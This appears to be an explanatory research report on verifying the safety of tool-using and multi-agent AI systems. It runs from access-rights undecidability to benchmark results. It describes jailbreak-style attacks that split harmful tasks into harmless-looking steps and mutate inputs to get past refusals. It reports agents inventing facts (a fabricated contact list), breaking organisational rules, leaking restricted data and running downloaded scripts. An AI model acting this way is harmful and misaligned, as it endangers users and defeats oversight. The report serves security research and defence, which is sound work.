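In Spera's basic model, the list of capabilities is finite and fixed. Real systems create users, processes and files as they run, which can make the question far harder. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed this for access rights in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They describe a system by a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell holds the subject's rights over the object, such as "own" or "read". A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of operations. These operations can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

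Suppose the owner plans to let the accounts agent read the payroll file and wants to know whether an outsider's agent could ever gain the same right. Harrison and colleagues say a right leaks when a command enters it into a cell of the matrix that lacked it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands produces a leak. Ordinary file sharing is a leak by this definition, so they advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. Here that would mean removing the owner, who could hand out the right at any time.

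They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that records the machine's state.
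3. Commands imitate the machine's moves. When the machine moves past the used part of the tape, a command creates a new subject.
4. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide in every case whether the right will leak. Each command in this construction tests a few rights and changes a few cells, and a reviewer could understand any of them in a minute, but it is difficult to work out what sequences of commands can do. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) similarly observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection operations may interact in extremely complex ways.

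The question becomes answerable under some restrictions.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No | |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes | NP-complete if the commands are part of the question |
| Commands never create anything | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Only the take-grant rules apply | Yes | Proportional to the size of the system |

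Purdue University's lecture notes, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, include the case without deletion, which shows that deletion isn't the cause of the problem. Limiting each command to one operation helps in theory, but even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the original proof about the computational complexity of the one-operation case.

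If commands cannot create subjects or objects, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, so a search through them must end, though it may take a long time. Ten subjects, twenty objects and three rights give 600 yes-or-no entries and 2⁶⁰⁰ possible matrices. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

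The take-grant model avoids this by fixing the rules. A subject with the "take" right over an entity can acquire any right that entity holds. A subject with the "grant" right over an entity can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new objects and remove rights. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the system. A quick answer is therefore possible even with no limit on the number of objects, if the rules for passing on rights are simple enough.

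Simple rules can't express every policy a firm might want. In the take-grant model, a subject that can grant rights to another can grant all the rights it holds, so the firm couldn't let the accounts agent share invoices with the tax service while forbidding it to share the payroll file. Designers of a framework that starts worker agents and gives them permissions face a similar choice. The more freely they write the rules for passing permissions on, the less they can expect a general method to check those rules.

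Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. An assessor may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe, or find a method that works for a useful class of systems. The model leaves out what programs do with the data they read. The accounts agent could copy the payroll into an email without anyone gaining a right over the file, so a proof that no right leaks would not rule out disclosure.

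### Agents that can run any program

Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply similar reasoning to agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. In their model, a language model repeatedly asks a computing device to run a program and reads the result. The agent is unsafe if it ever requests a program that behaves like a known dangerous one. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

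A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if one of them is an interpreter, a tool that runs other programs, because the agent can make an approved call and supply a dangerous program as its input. The accounts agent could do this if it used the version of the invoice-matching skill that needs a shell. Spera's closure would be of little use there, because a single capability would cover nearly everything a program can do.

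Real agents have time limits, finite memory and finite values. Franco and Gershenson show that safety is decidable under these limits. All three limits are necessary. Deciding safety is again PSPACE-complete in the worst case, even with a full description of the agent. For a context of L entries with values up to B, their bound on the number of contexts is (B + 3)ᴸ. With B = 10 and L = 20, which is far smaller than anything in use, the bound is about 2 × 10²².

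These results concern worst cases, and some are contrived. One proof uses an agent that runs the safety predictor on its own description and then does the opposite of the prediction. A bookkeeping agent has no reason to behave like this. The results rule out a single checker that is always right about every agent, but they leave open how well a less ambitious checker would do on the agents that firms actually use.

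### Checking parts against each other

Spera's theorem applies when assessors check each part without regard to the others. Assume-guarantee reasoning, an established method for verifying software that runs in parallel, instead checks each part under stated assumptions about its surroundings. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ to mean that component C guarantees G under assumption A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations.

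The firm could try three such contracts:

- The file reader guarantees that all confidential content carries a label.
- The model and its harness assume that labels are correct, and guarantee that anything derived from labelled content keeps its label.
- The mail tool assumes that confidential content arrives with a label, and guarantees that it sends no labelled content outside the firm.

If all three hold, no confidential file leaves by mail, although the agent can both read and send. This is consistent with Spera's theorem, because the contracts remove the rule that led from reading and sending to disclosure. The difficulty is that a model can summarise the payroll in new words and drop the label, and nobody knows how to prove that it won't. The harness could label everything the model writes after it has seen one confidential file, which would make the guarantee easy to keep, but the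 agent could then no longer answer most suppliers.

Spera replies that assume-guarantee reasoning verifies a fixed composition against a property chosen beforehand, whereas the closure covers a growing set of capabilities. The growing set is a real difference, but the choice of property is less of one, because Spera's assessor has to choose the forbidden set in advance too. Spera adds that two components can each keep their guarantees and still produce a forbidden result. This is true when the guarantees don't cover that result, as with "the mail tool delivers messages intact", but it is a reason to write stronger contracts.

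Assumptions among several agents can be circular, with each agent relying on all the others to meet their obligations. This reasoning is sound if the obligations are prohibitions and each agent will keep its own at the next step as long as every agent has kept theirs so far, because no agent can then be the first to break one. But the argument only works if every agent has accepted an obligation, so it doesn't cover systems that include unknown agents on the open web, which have accepted none.

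Changes to a system are also a problem, although a smaller one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how to reuse the proofs for individual modules and trace which of them depend on a condition that has changed, such as a payment provider's access policy. Someone still has to check that the modules in each combination are compatible. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a general method of this kind for arbitrary arrangements of agents, and it lists the unpredictable output of language models as an open challenge.

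Marketplace skills don't come with such contracts. Jiang and colleagues' survey defines a skill in four parts, none of which covers what the skill assumes about the other installed skills or what it will never do.

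## How much danger appears only when tools and skills are combined?

Spera's theorem establishes that some combinations of safe parts are unsafe, but not how many. Testing every combination is infeasible. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue of 32 tools they assembled at Microsoft to test security rules. Ten of the tools cover functions such as reading files, querying a database and sending messages, and the other 22 copy the tools of a working coding agent.

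Thirty-two tools make 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, which a patient team could test. But an agent calls its tools in a particular order and can use the same one more than once, so six calls can follow 32⁶ = 1,073,741,824 different sequences, or about 652 million if no tool appears twice. Testing all 1.07 billion sequences at one per second would take 34 years. One more tool from a marketplace would add another 218 million. One run per sequence wouldn't be enough, because an agent can respond differently to the same request.

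Because the agent chooses its calls as it goes, the risk depends on the path as well as the tools. The accounts agent may disclose salaries if it reads the payroll file before mailing a supplier, but not if it sends the mail first. The closure is the same in both cases because it ignores the order of calls. The risk also depends on which data the agent reads. A file reader cleared for confidential documents may read only public ones in a session, in which case mailing the results does no harm.

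### Searching for dangerous chains

Most of the billion sequences lead nowhere, so an assessor can search for the dangerous ones instead of trying them all. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, started from the calls that could do serious damage and worked backwards. Their method is a form of fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many altered inputs to see which ones cause a fault. They applied it to 20 popular open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, with 998 tools between them. All the applications ran on GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI released in late 2025. The search had four steps:

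1. The program read each tool's source code, looking for risky operations such as running a command, querying a database or fetching a web address. It kept the 199 tools in which outside input could reach such an operation. Wu and colleagues call these sink tools.
2. It traced which other tools could supply that input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model then discarded chains that no realistic task would need, which left 2,388.
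3. For each chain, it wrote a request, ran the agent and compared the agent's calls with the intended ones. It repaired the request until the agent followed the chain five times in a row, which it achieved for 2,213 chains.
4. It introduced a malicious input, altered the input's form if the model refused it, and checked whether the dangerous operation had received it.

The search confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (82.7%) needed several tools, so a tester who examined tools one at a time would have found only the other 63. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent that has to fix a bug searches the web for a patch, downloads one, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they result in the agent running a stranger's code on the user's machine.

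Some of the 302 vulnerabilities must share a sink tool, because every chain ends in one and there are more vulnerabilities than sink tools. Restricting what one of these tools accepts might therefore close several chains at once, so a single tool may be the best place to stop a danger that requires a combination. Wu and colleagues recommend restrictions of this kind.

The malicious input came from the user in 225 cases and from material the agent read, such as a web page, in 140. Hostile users are a serious concern for a company that offers a hosted agent to the public. The owner of the accounts agent has no reason to attack it, so the 140 cases are a better guide to that firm's risk.

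Wu and colleagues also measured how much work an attack takes. On a sample of 200 chains, the first version of the request led the agent along the intended chain in only 27% of runs, although it listed the steps in order. Repairs raised this to 95%. On a separate sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original malicious input worked in 18% of trials, and altered versions worked in 89%. Multiplying these rates suggests that a first attempt would succeed about 5% of the time and a fully tuned one about 85%, but only roughly, because the samples differ. The 5% estimate is probably too high, because the 100 vulnerabilities were ones the program had already exploited.

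A hand check of the 200 chains found that 91.5% were correct from end to end. It could not show how many real chains the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking steps

An attacker may not need a software flaw if the agent will do the damage on request. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would complete a harmful task when a malicious user split it into innocent-looking requests. In their example, the user asks the agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because a copy exists, and finally to clear out old archives, which deletes the only remaining copy.

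The 483 test cases were set in simulated environments that included banking, travel and office work. Each case had a chain of two to six tool calls, and only the last call was meant to reveal the harm. One language model planned the chain, another component ran it in the simulation to make sure it worked, and a third wrote the user's requests. The agent under test was given an invented conversation in which it had already carried out the early steps. The attacking model then had up to three turns to get the agent to take the final step.

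The eight models were from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.2 and Magistral Small. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. The rate was above 90% for every model except Magistral Small, where it was 77.8%. Magistral Small refused only about 3% of the time and seems to have failed mostly because it couldn't do the tasks.

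These rates assume an attacker who knows the tools, the available data and the starting state of the system. Li and colleagues also ran a test on real file and browser tools, in which the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. Against GPT-4.1, on 32 matched tasks, the success rate was 35.5%, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised without a prepared chain. The lower rates can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone, because the tools and tasks also differed. But they are probably closer to what an outsider could achieve against the accounts agent, while 91.2% is closer to what an employee who knew the system could do.

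Another comparison measures more directly how much the combination adds. Across 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time. When the attacker skipped the earlier steps and pursued the same final goal in a single well-worded request, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time. The chain therefore accounts for only about 22 percentage points of the headline 95.1%.

There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The benchmark contains only chains that worked in the simulation. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, and Li and colleagues had not yet checked its judgments against those of humans. Each result comes from a single run.

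Agents may fail because they consider one request at a time, so Li and colleagues tested an instruction to weigh harms and benefits across the full conversation before each call. On GPT-4.1, it cut the attack's success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7%. When they gave the attacking model the exact text of the defence, its final success rate fell by about 7 points. Instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step, the model tried to argue its way past the defence, which gave the agent a reason to refuse. This suggests that the attack works largely because the conversation shows no sign of being one.

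### Results on newer models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) extended the method and tested it on newer models. Its benchmark has 644 cases across 28 environments and covers five kinds of attack. In tool chaining, the attacker leads the agent through a series of calls that each look harmless. In intent hijacking, the attacker tries over several turns to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the difference in percentage points.

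| Model | Released | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 74.0 | 94.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 46.2 | 95.9 | 49.7 |

Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the tasks were harmful by checking that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them. Yet an agent running on GPT-5.1 completed 94.6% of the tool-chaining tasks once the attacker split them up. The model probably didn't recognise the tasks in pieces. Indifference to the harm is a less likely explanation, since the model refused the tasks when they were whole.

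The differences in the last column are largest for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models that best resisted persuasion. Persuasion alone worked so often on Qwen3 that chaining could add little. If this pattern holds, combinations will account for a growing share of the remaining danger as models get better at refusing open requests, even if the total danger falls.

Some of the gap between tool chaining and intent hijacking may come from conversation length. The attacker had up to 20 turns for tool chaining but only 7 for intent hijacking, and success rates in the benchmark rose with the number of turns.

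The results of a simple defence are consistent with the table. Jiang and colleagues added a safety reminder to each agent's standing instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut intent hijacking by three quarters, from 27.2% to 6.9%, but tool chaining by only about a fifth, from 73.3% to 57.9%. A reminder to refuse harmful tasks is of limited use when the model doesn't recognise the task as harmful.

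All six models have newer successors, so the percentages apply to agents of late 2025 at best. They also don't show steady improvement up to that point, since GPT-5.1 did no better against tool chaining than GPT-4o.

### Pairs of skills that pass inspection separately

A dangerous combination of skills can arise without an attacker's help, because the owner creates it by installing packages. *When Safe Skills Collide* measures how often two skills that each pass inspection would fail it together. The researchers downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. A program labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network, receiving data from a network, reading environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), starting other programs, using credentials, and collecting information about the system.

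The researchers also drew up ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, based on earlier lists of threats. The last column of the table shows how many of 20 sampled matches a human auditor accepted as real risks.

| Forbidden combination | Capabilities required | Pairs of skills that match | Accepted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, send data | 17,808 | 5 |
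| Credential theft | Use credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, send data | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Collect system information, send data | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Send data, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
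| Lateral movement | Use credentials, send data, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Receive data, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The individual check removes any skill that matches one of these combinations by itself. It removed 869 skills, more than half the collection, and left 651. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%. Many of the flagged pairs match more than one combination.

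The labels behind that figure are poor. The program assigns a capability whenever certain wording appears in a skill's code or instructions, so "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that the skill uses credentials. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 50 of the skills, its average agreement with the program's labels, beyond chance, was only 0.17 out of 1. It was 0.50 for sending data but 0.03 for reading files. Reading files is one of the two capabilities in the data exfiltration combination, which accounts for 72% of the flagged pairs.

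For this reason, the researchers rely on the audit instead of the raw count. Two language models judged 200 sampled matches, and a human auditor then decided whether the capabilities were real and the harm plausible. After weighting the combinations by how common they are, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of matches are real risks, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. However, the auditor saw the models' verdicts first and upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed, so the human check may not have been very independent.

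The 18.2% is a share of matches, but the share of pairs is more useful to an owner. The researchers estimate that 4.05% of all 211,575 pairs are real risks, assuming that when a pair matches several combinations, the matches are either all real or all false. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 6.78%. Even at 4.05%, the risks accumulate as the owner installs more skills. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would make 45 pairs. On average, the program would flag about ten of these pairs, and about two would be real risks.

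The researchers studied only pairs of skills and left larger sets to future work. With their ten combinations, however, any larger set of individually safe skills that fails the check must contain a pair that also fails, because each listed combination of three capabilities includes a listed combination of two. This result follows from how the researchers wrote the list. Other harms may involve no such pair, as with the encrypted payroll file, which takes three capabilities to disclose.

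The count also leaves out the tools an agent already has. The accounts agent could already read files and send mail on Monday, so for that agent much of the 22.25% is existing danger. A pair that let it start other programs would be a bigger change.

In a comparison of related work, Li and colleagues list other studies in which harmless-looking parts combine to cause harm. One, by Xie and colleagues (June 2026), found harmful combinations of marketplace skills and checked the paths in a sandbox. In another, Steinberg and Gal's *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), harmless-looking coding tasks add up to a security flaw. In a third, by Ahad and colleagues, an orchestrator splits one harmful request into innocent sub-tasks.

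### Does a dangerous pair change what the model does?

*When Safe Skills Collide* also tested whether models would act on the combinations, focusing on the dropper, in which an agent downloads, saves and runs a program. The researchers took 13 flagged pairs that all included the same popular note-taking skill. For each pair, they put the text of both skills in the model's instructions and explicitly asked it to download and run a script. They recorded the commands the model issued but did not check whether any script was downloaded or run.

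Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the script in 36. A cleaner repeat ran nine trials per model on three of the pairs. Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence every time, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other developers received the same request without working tools, so the researchers could only judge their written replies. Three, including two DeepSeek V4 models, complied fully in all nine trials, and Qwen3.7-max did so in one.

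The outcome depended on the model when the pairs and the request were held constant. The researchers next kept the request constant and changed the skills, using the six models from other developers and three runs of each.

| Skills in the model's instructions | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The note-taking skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner only | 11 of 18 |
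| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the flagged pair than with an unrelated pair. If the combination had prompted the behaviour, compliance should have been highest in the last row. It isn't clear why adding any skill should lower compliance. The samples are small, and two models changing their answers in all three runs would account for the whole gap between 17 and 11.

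A more basic limit of the control is that its models had no tools, so a pair of skills couldn't give them the ability to do anything. In the trials with Claude models, the test software supplied a command line and a file reader, which are enough to download and run a script whatever skills are present. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a dangerous pair doesn't make a model more willing to carry out an openly suspicious request, but they don't test what happens when a pair gives an agent an ability it lacked before.

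A model's disposition to issue forbidden calls can also change with the test setup, so measuring it once is not enough. In an earlier batch, where the researchers described capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying real skill files, Sonnet 4.6 issued forbidden calls in 10 of 27 trials, compared with 4 for Haiku 4.5. With real skill files, Sonnet issued none in 80 trials across three of the forbidden combinations.

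### Possible harm and realised harm

These studies count different things, and it is easy to quote a figure for possible harm as if it were a rate of actual harm.

| Result | What had to happen for a case to count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22.25% of skill pairs | Two sets of labels matched a forbidden combination | Possible harm, with many false alarms |
| 18.2% of matches | A person found the capabilities real and the harm plausible | Possible harm |
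| 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities | A malicious input reached a dangerous operation after tuning | Harm that a determined attacker could cause |
| 91.2% in STAC, 73.3% to 96.3% in AgentLAB | An agent completed a harmful task in a test environment | Realised harm under attack, in a test |
| 39 of 39 trials with Haiku 4.5 | The model issued at least the download command | Attempted harm |

The results on possible harm support the view that combinations are the main problem, since most of the vulnerabilities Wu and colleagues found don't exist for a single tool. The skills experiments instead suggest that the response depends on the model, because the same request with the same pair of skills produced anything from full compliance to complete refusal.

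The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the requests were so different. In the skills experiments, the request was openly suspicious, so a cautious model could refuse it. In the tool-chaining tests, the attacker tried to avoid giving the model anything suspicious to recognise. The AgentLAB results varied less between models for tool chaining, where attack success rates ranged from 73% to 96%, a spread of 23 points, than for open persuasion, where they ranged from 27% to 78%, a spread of 51. A model's disposition seems to matter most when the harm is visible in the request, while combinations seem to matter most when the harm is hidden.

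For the firm, this means that changing the model can alter the risk as much as changing the skills. If the vendor replaced a model like Sonnet 4.6 with one like Haiku 4.5, the accounts agent might start to obey requests it used to refuse, even with the same packages installed. A more cautious model would reduce the risk, but less so against a series of supplier emails that each ask for something reasonable.

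A cleaner experiment would give an agent only the abilities its skills provide. It would compare how often harm occurs with no skills, with each skill alone and with both, using the same model and the same ordinary tasks. Ordinary tasks matter because every result in the table that involves a running agent also involves an attacker or an openly harmful request. None of these figures would include an accounts agent that mistakenly mailed the payroll to a supplier because the task seemed to call for it.

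## What does unbounded interaction between agents add to the risk?

Most experiments on tool chains and skills tested one agent at a time. When agents interact, they can cause harm even when nobody intends it and each agent acts sensibly. Reid and colleagues based their 2025 guide on the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

Interaction is unbounded when nobody has set a limit on the number of agents, messages, rounds or newly created agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so an assessor can know every agent well and still have seen almost none of the ways they affect each other.

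### Six ways a group can fail

The 2025 guide lists six failure modes for agents controlled by a single organisation, so these failures can occur even in the most unified governance tier. The examples are invented, but each shows a single mechanism of failure.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an error and the others build on it. For example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A person in any of those jobs might have questioned the figure, but a language model tends to treat its input as correct.

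Communication between agents can fail without any error. For example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand overloads the substation.

Two of the failure modes lead agents to agree on something false. In monoculture collapse, the agents share a weakness. Five fraud detectors built on one model can all miss the same scheme without exchanging any messages. Under conformity bias, the agents begin with different answers and move towards whichever one a peer has stated most confidently. Hiding the answers until every agent has voted would help against conformity bias but would not fix a shared weakness.

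An agent can also fail because it models the other agents poorly, a problem Reid and colleagues call deficient theory of mind. Suppose a shop's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent places huge orders based on the current price, while the pricing agent raises that price by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the stock arrives, because neither agent allowed for how the other would respond to the forecast.

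Agents with mixed motives may predict each other quite well but have conflicting goals. In another invented shop, one agent has to keep products in stock and another has to keep cash free. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the shop loses its bulk discounts.

### Long chains of dependent steps

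Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each needs the one before it, and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% per step, it would be about 90%. The calculation also assumes that nothing later in the chain corrects an earlier mistake.

When similar models perform the steps, their errors are not independent. If one model performs all the steps, its errors will tend to cluster in jobs with some feature it handles badly. In the extreme case, it gets every step right in 99% of jobs and every step wrong in the rest, so the chain succeeds 99% of the time, however long it is. Shared weaknesses therefore make a long chain more reliable than it would be if errors were independent.

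Blind spots that agents share are harmful where a firm relies on redundancy. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, all three would miss a given error one time in a thousand if they were independent, but one time in ten if they were copies with identical blind spots.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment on a chain of model rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

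That is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which a person checking a single rewrite could easily miss. But a humorous version for teenagers may omit a detail by design, so the measured loss includes intended omissions as well as mistakes. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current models.

### False claims that spread

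In a group, one agent can pass a false claim to several others at once. Suppose each agent that accepts the claim passes it to three more, and each of those accepts it with probability 0.4. Each accepting agent then leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new acceptances on average, so the expected number of new acceptances grows each round and reaches 1.2²⁰, or about 38, in round 20. If the probability is 0.3, the factor is 0.9 and the claim dies out after about ten agents, on average, have accepted it, including the first.

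So a modest difference in how readily agents accept claims determines whether an error stays small. The number of contacts matters just as much. If each agent has three contacts, the claim dies out when the acceptance rate is below one in three, but with 20 contacts the rate has to be below one in 20. A firm that lets its agents contact anyone gives up control over the number of contacts.

Even with a factor of 1.2, the false claim disappears on its own about 56% of the time because the first few agents happen to reject it. A tester who plants one false claim and sees it disappear therefore learns very little about whether such claims can spread.

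The calculation assumes that each agent decides independently, hears the claim only once and always passes it to agents that haven't heard it. In a small group, agents will sometimes pass the claim to others that have already heard it, which slows the spread. Conformity bias makes these repeated hearings matter, since an agent that rejects a claim from one peer may accept it after hearing it from a third.

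Similar models break the first assumption. Suppose every agent runs on the same model, which accepts 30% of false claims, always the same ones. Then 70% of false claims stop immediately, while each of the others reaches three times as many new agents every round and could reach 59,049 in the tenth, if there are that many. The average factor in the first round is still 0.9, which looks safe, so an average acceptance rate isn't enough to show that such a group is safe.

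An attacker can try to design content that nearly every agent accepts. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which a single manipulated image spread through ordinary contact between agents, in networks of up to a million. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size, as expected when the number of compromised agents multiplies each round.

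A false claim also spread in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a digital workspace (Reid et al., 2026). In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event, and one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed.

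The four agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents ran on more than one model, but this didn't prevent the error. The claim reached some agents through a file rather than a message, so a monitor that read only their messages could have missed it.

### Rules that span several agents

Some failures don't involve a false claim. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which agents acted reasonably on what they could see but together broke a rule of the organisation. They built five simulated workplaces, ran ten models in each, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and analysed 1,158 runs in all. The table gives the main result for each workplace.

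| What the organisation required | Runs | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Credits to one customer stay under a shared cap | 60 | 78.3% |
| Restricted data go only to people with permission | 90 | 77.8% |
| A contract goes to the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 240 | 62.1% |
| The final email states correctly whether a discount has approval | 150 | 25.3% |
| An incident report doesn't falsely blame a vendor because a vice-president did | 120 | 20.0% |

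In the first workplace, five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could issue small credits without approval and look up earlier payments. In 47 of the 60 runs, the credits together exceeded the cap. When Ma and colleagues increased the pressure to perform, the agents issued larger payments and checked the history less often.

The last row shows the agents conforming to rank. When an intern made the same false accusation as the vice-president, the agents repeated it in only 1.7% of runs. They also opened fewer evidence records when the accusation came from the vice-president. A follow-up of 48 runs suggested that power over the reviewing agent mattered more than the title, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

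No model was safest in all five workplaces. The average agreement between the models' rankings was 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A firm that switched models to reduce one of these failures could make another more common.

Ma and colleagues designed the workplaces to bring out these failures, so the percentages aren't estimates for ordinary offices. The headline rates also don't measure how often a single agent doing the whole job would have broken the same rules. Four of the five failures occurred with every model, and the false blame occurred with six of the ten, so the failures aren't peculiar to one model.

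### Delegation and newly created agents

The restricted-data workplace tested what is known in security as the confused deputy problem, in which an agent without permission to see something gets it through an agent that has permission. Here, an employee's question went through a relay agent to a specialist agent with wider access. The specialist could have checked what the employee was allowed to see, but it didn't do so in any of the 90 runs.

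In the 30 runs about personnel matters, the agents never disclosed pay to the employee, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21. The models may recognise pay as confidential without being told but need a rule for less obvious categories, and nobody passed that rule along with the request.

Delegation can also put several people's data in one agent's input. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of multi-party meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions. They also cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that models withhold information less reliably as an interaction gets longer. A test with a single exchange would therefore understate the risk for agents that can talk indefinitely.

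Hammond and colleagues warn that a goal may also become distorted as it passes down a chain of delegation, much as the news articles did. If an owner asks the accounts agent to "chase late invoices politely", the third agent in the chain might receive only "chase late invoices".

If agents can create sub-agents, the size of the system becomes uncertain. When every agent may start three others, five levels of delegation can produce up to 364 agents, counting the first. Harrison and colleagues' proof about access rights also relied on commands that create new subjects, so a firm that lets agents create sub-agents can't count on a general method to work out who may end up with which permission.

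A system of interacting agents is harder to stop than a single agent. Reid and colleagues use the term "orphaned instances" for delegates that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. Suppose an accounts agent starts one worker for each supplier, and its owner notices a wrong figure and shuts the agent down. The workers may keep sending the figure out. A change of permissions also has to reach every delegate while it is working, because a check at the start of the job would miss any later change.

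It may then be impossible to say which agent caused the harm. Sometimes the logs are incomplete, or the decisive step is hard to find even in complete logs. Reid and colleagues add that there may be no decisive step, because the outcome came from many actions that were each reasonable. The shared cap is an example, since none of the payments was wrong by itself.

### Agents that trade with each other

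In an agent market, the agents' owners have conflicting interests that no single organisation can reconcile. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent received a request for certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and had to find the cheapest business that offered all of them. The customer's benefit was the value of the purchase minus the price paid. The value was twice the average price of the items if everything matched, and zero otherwise.

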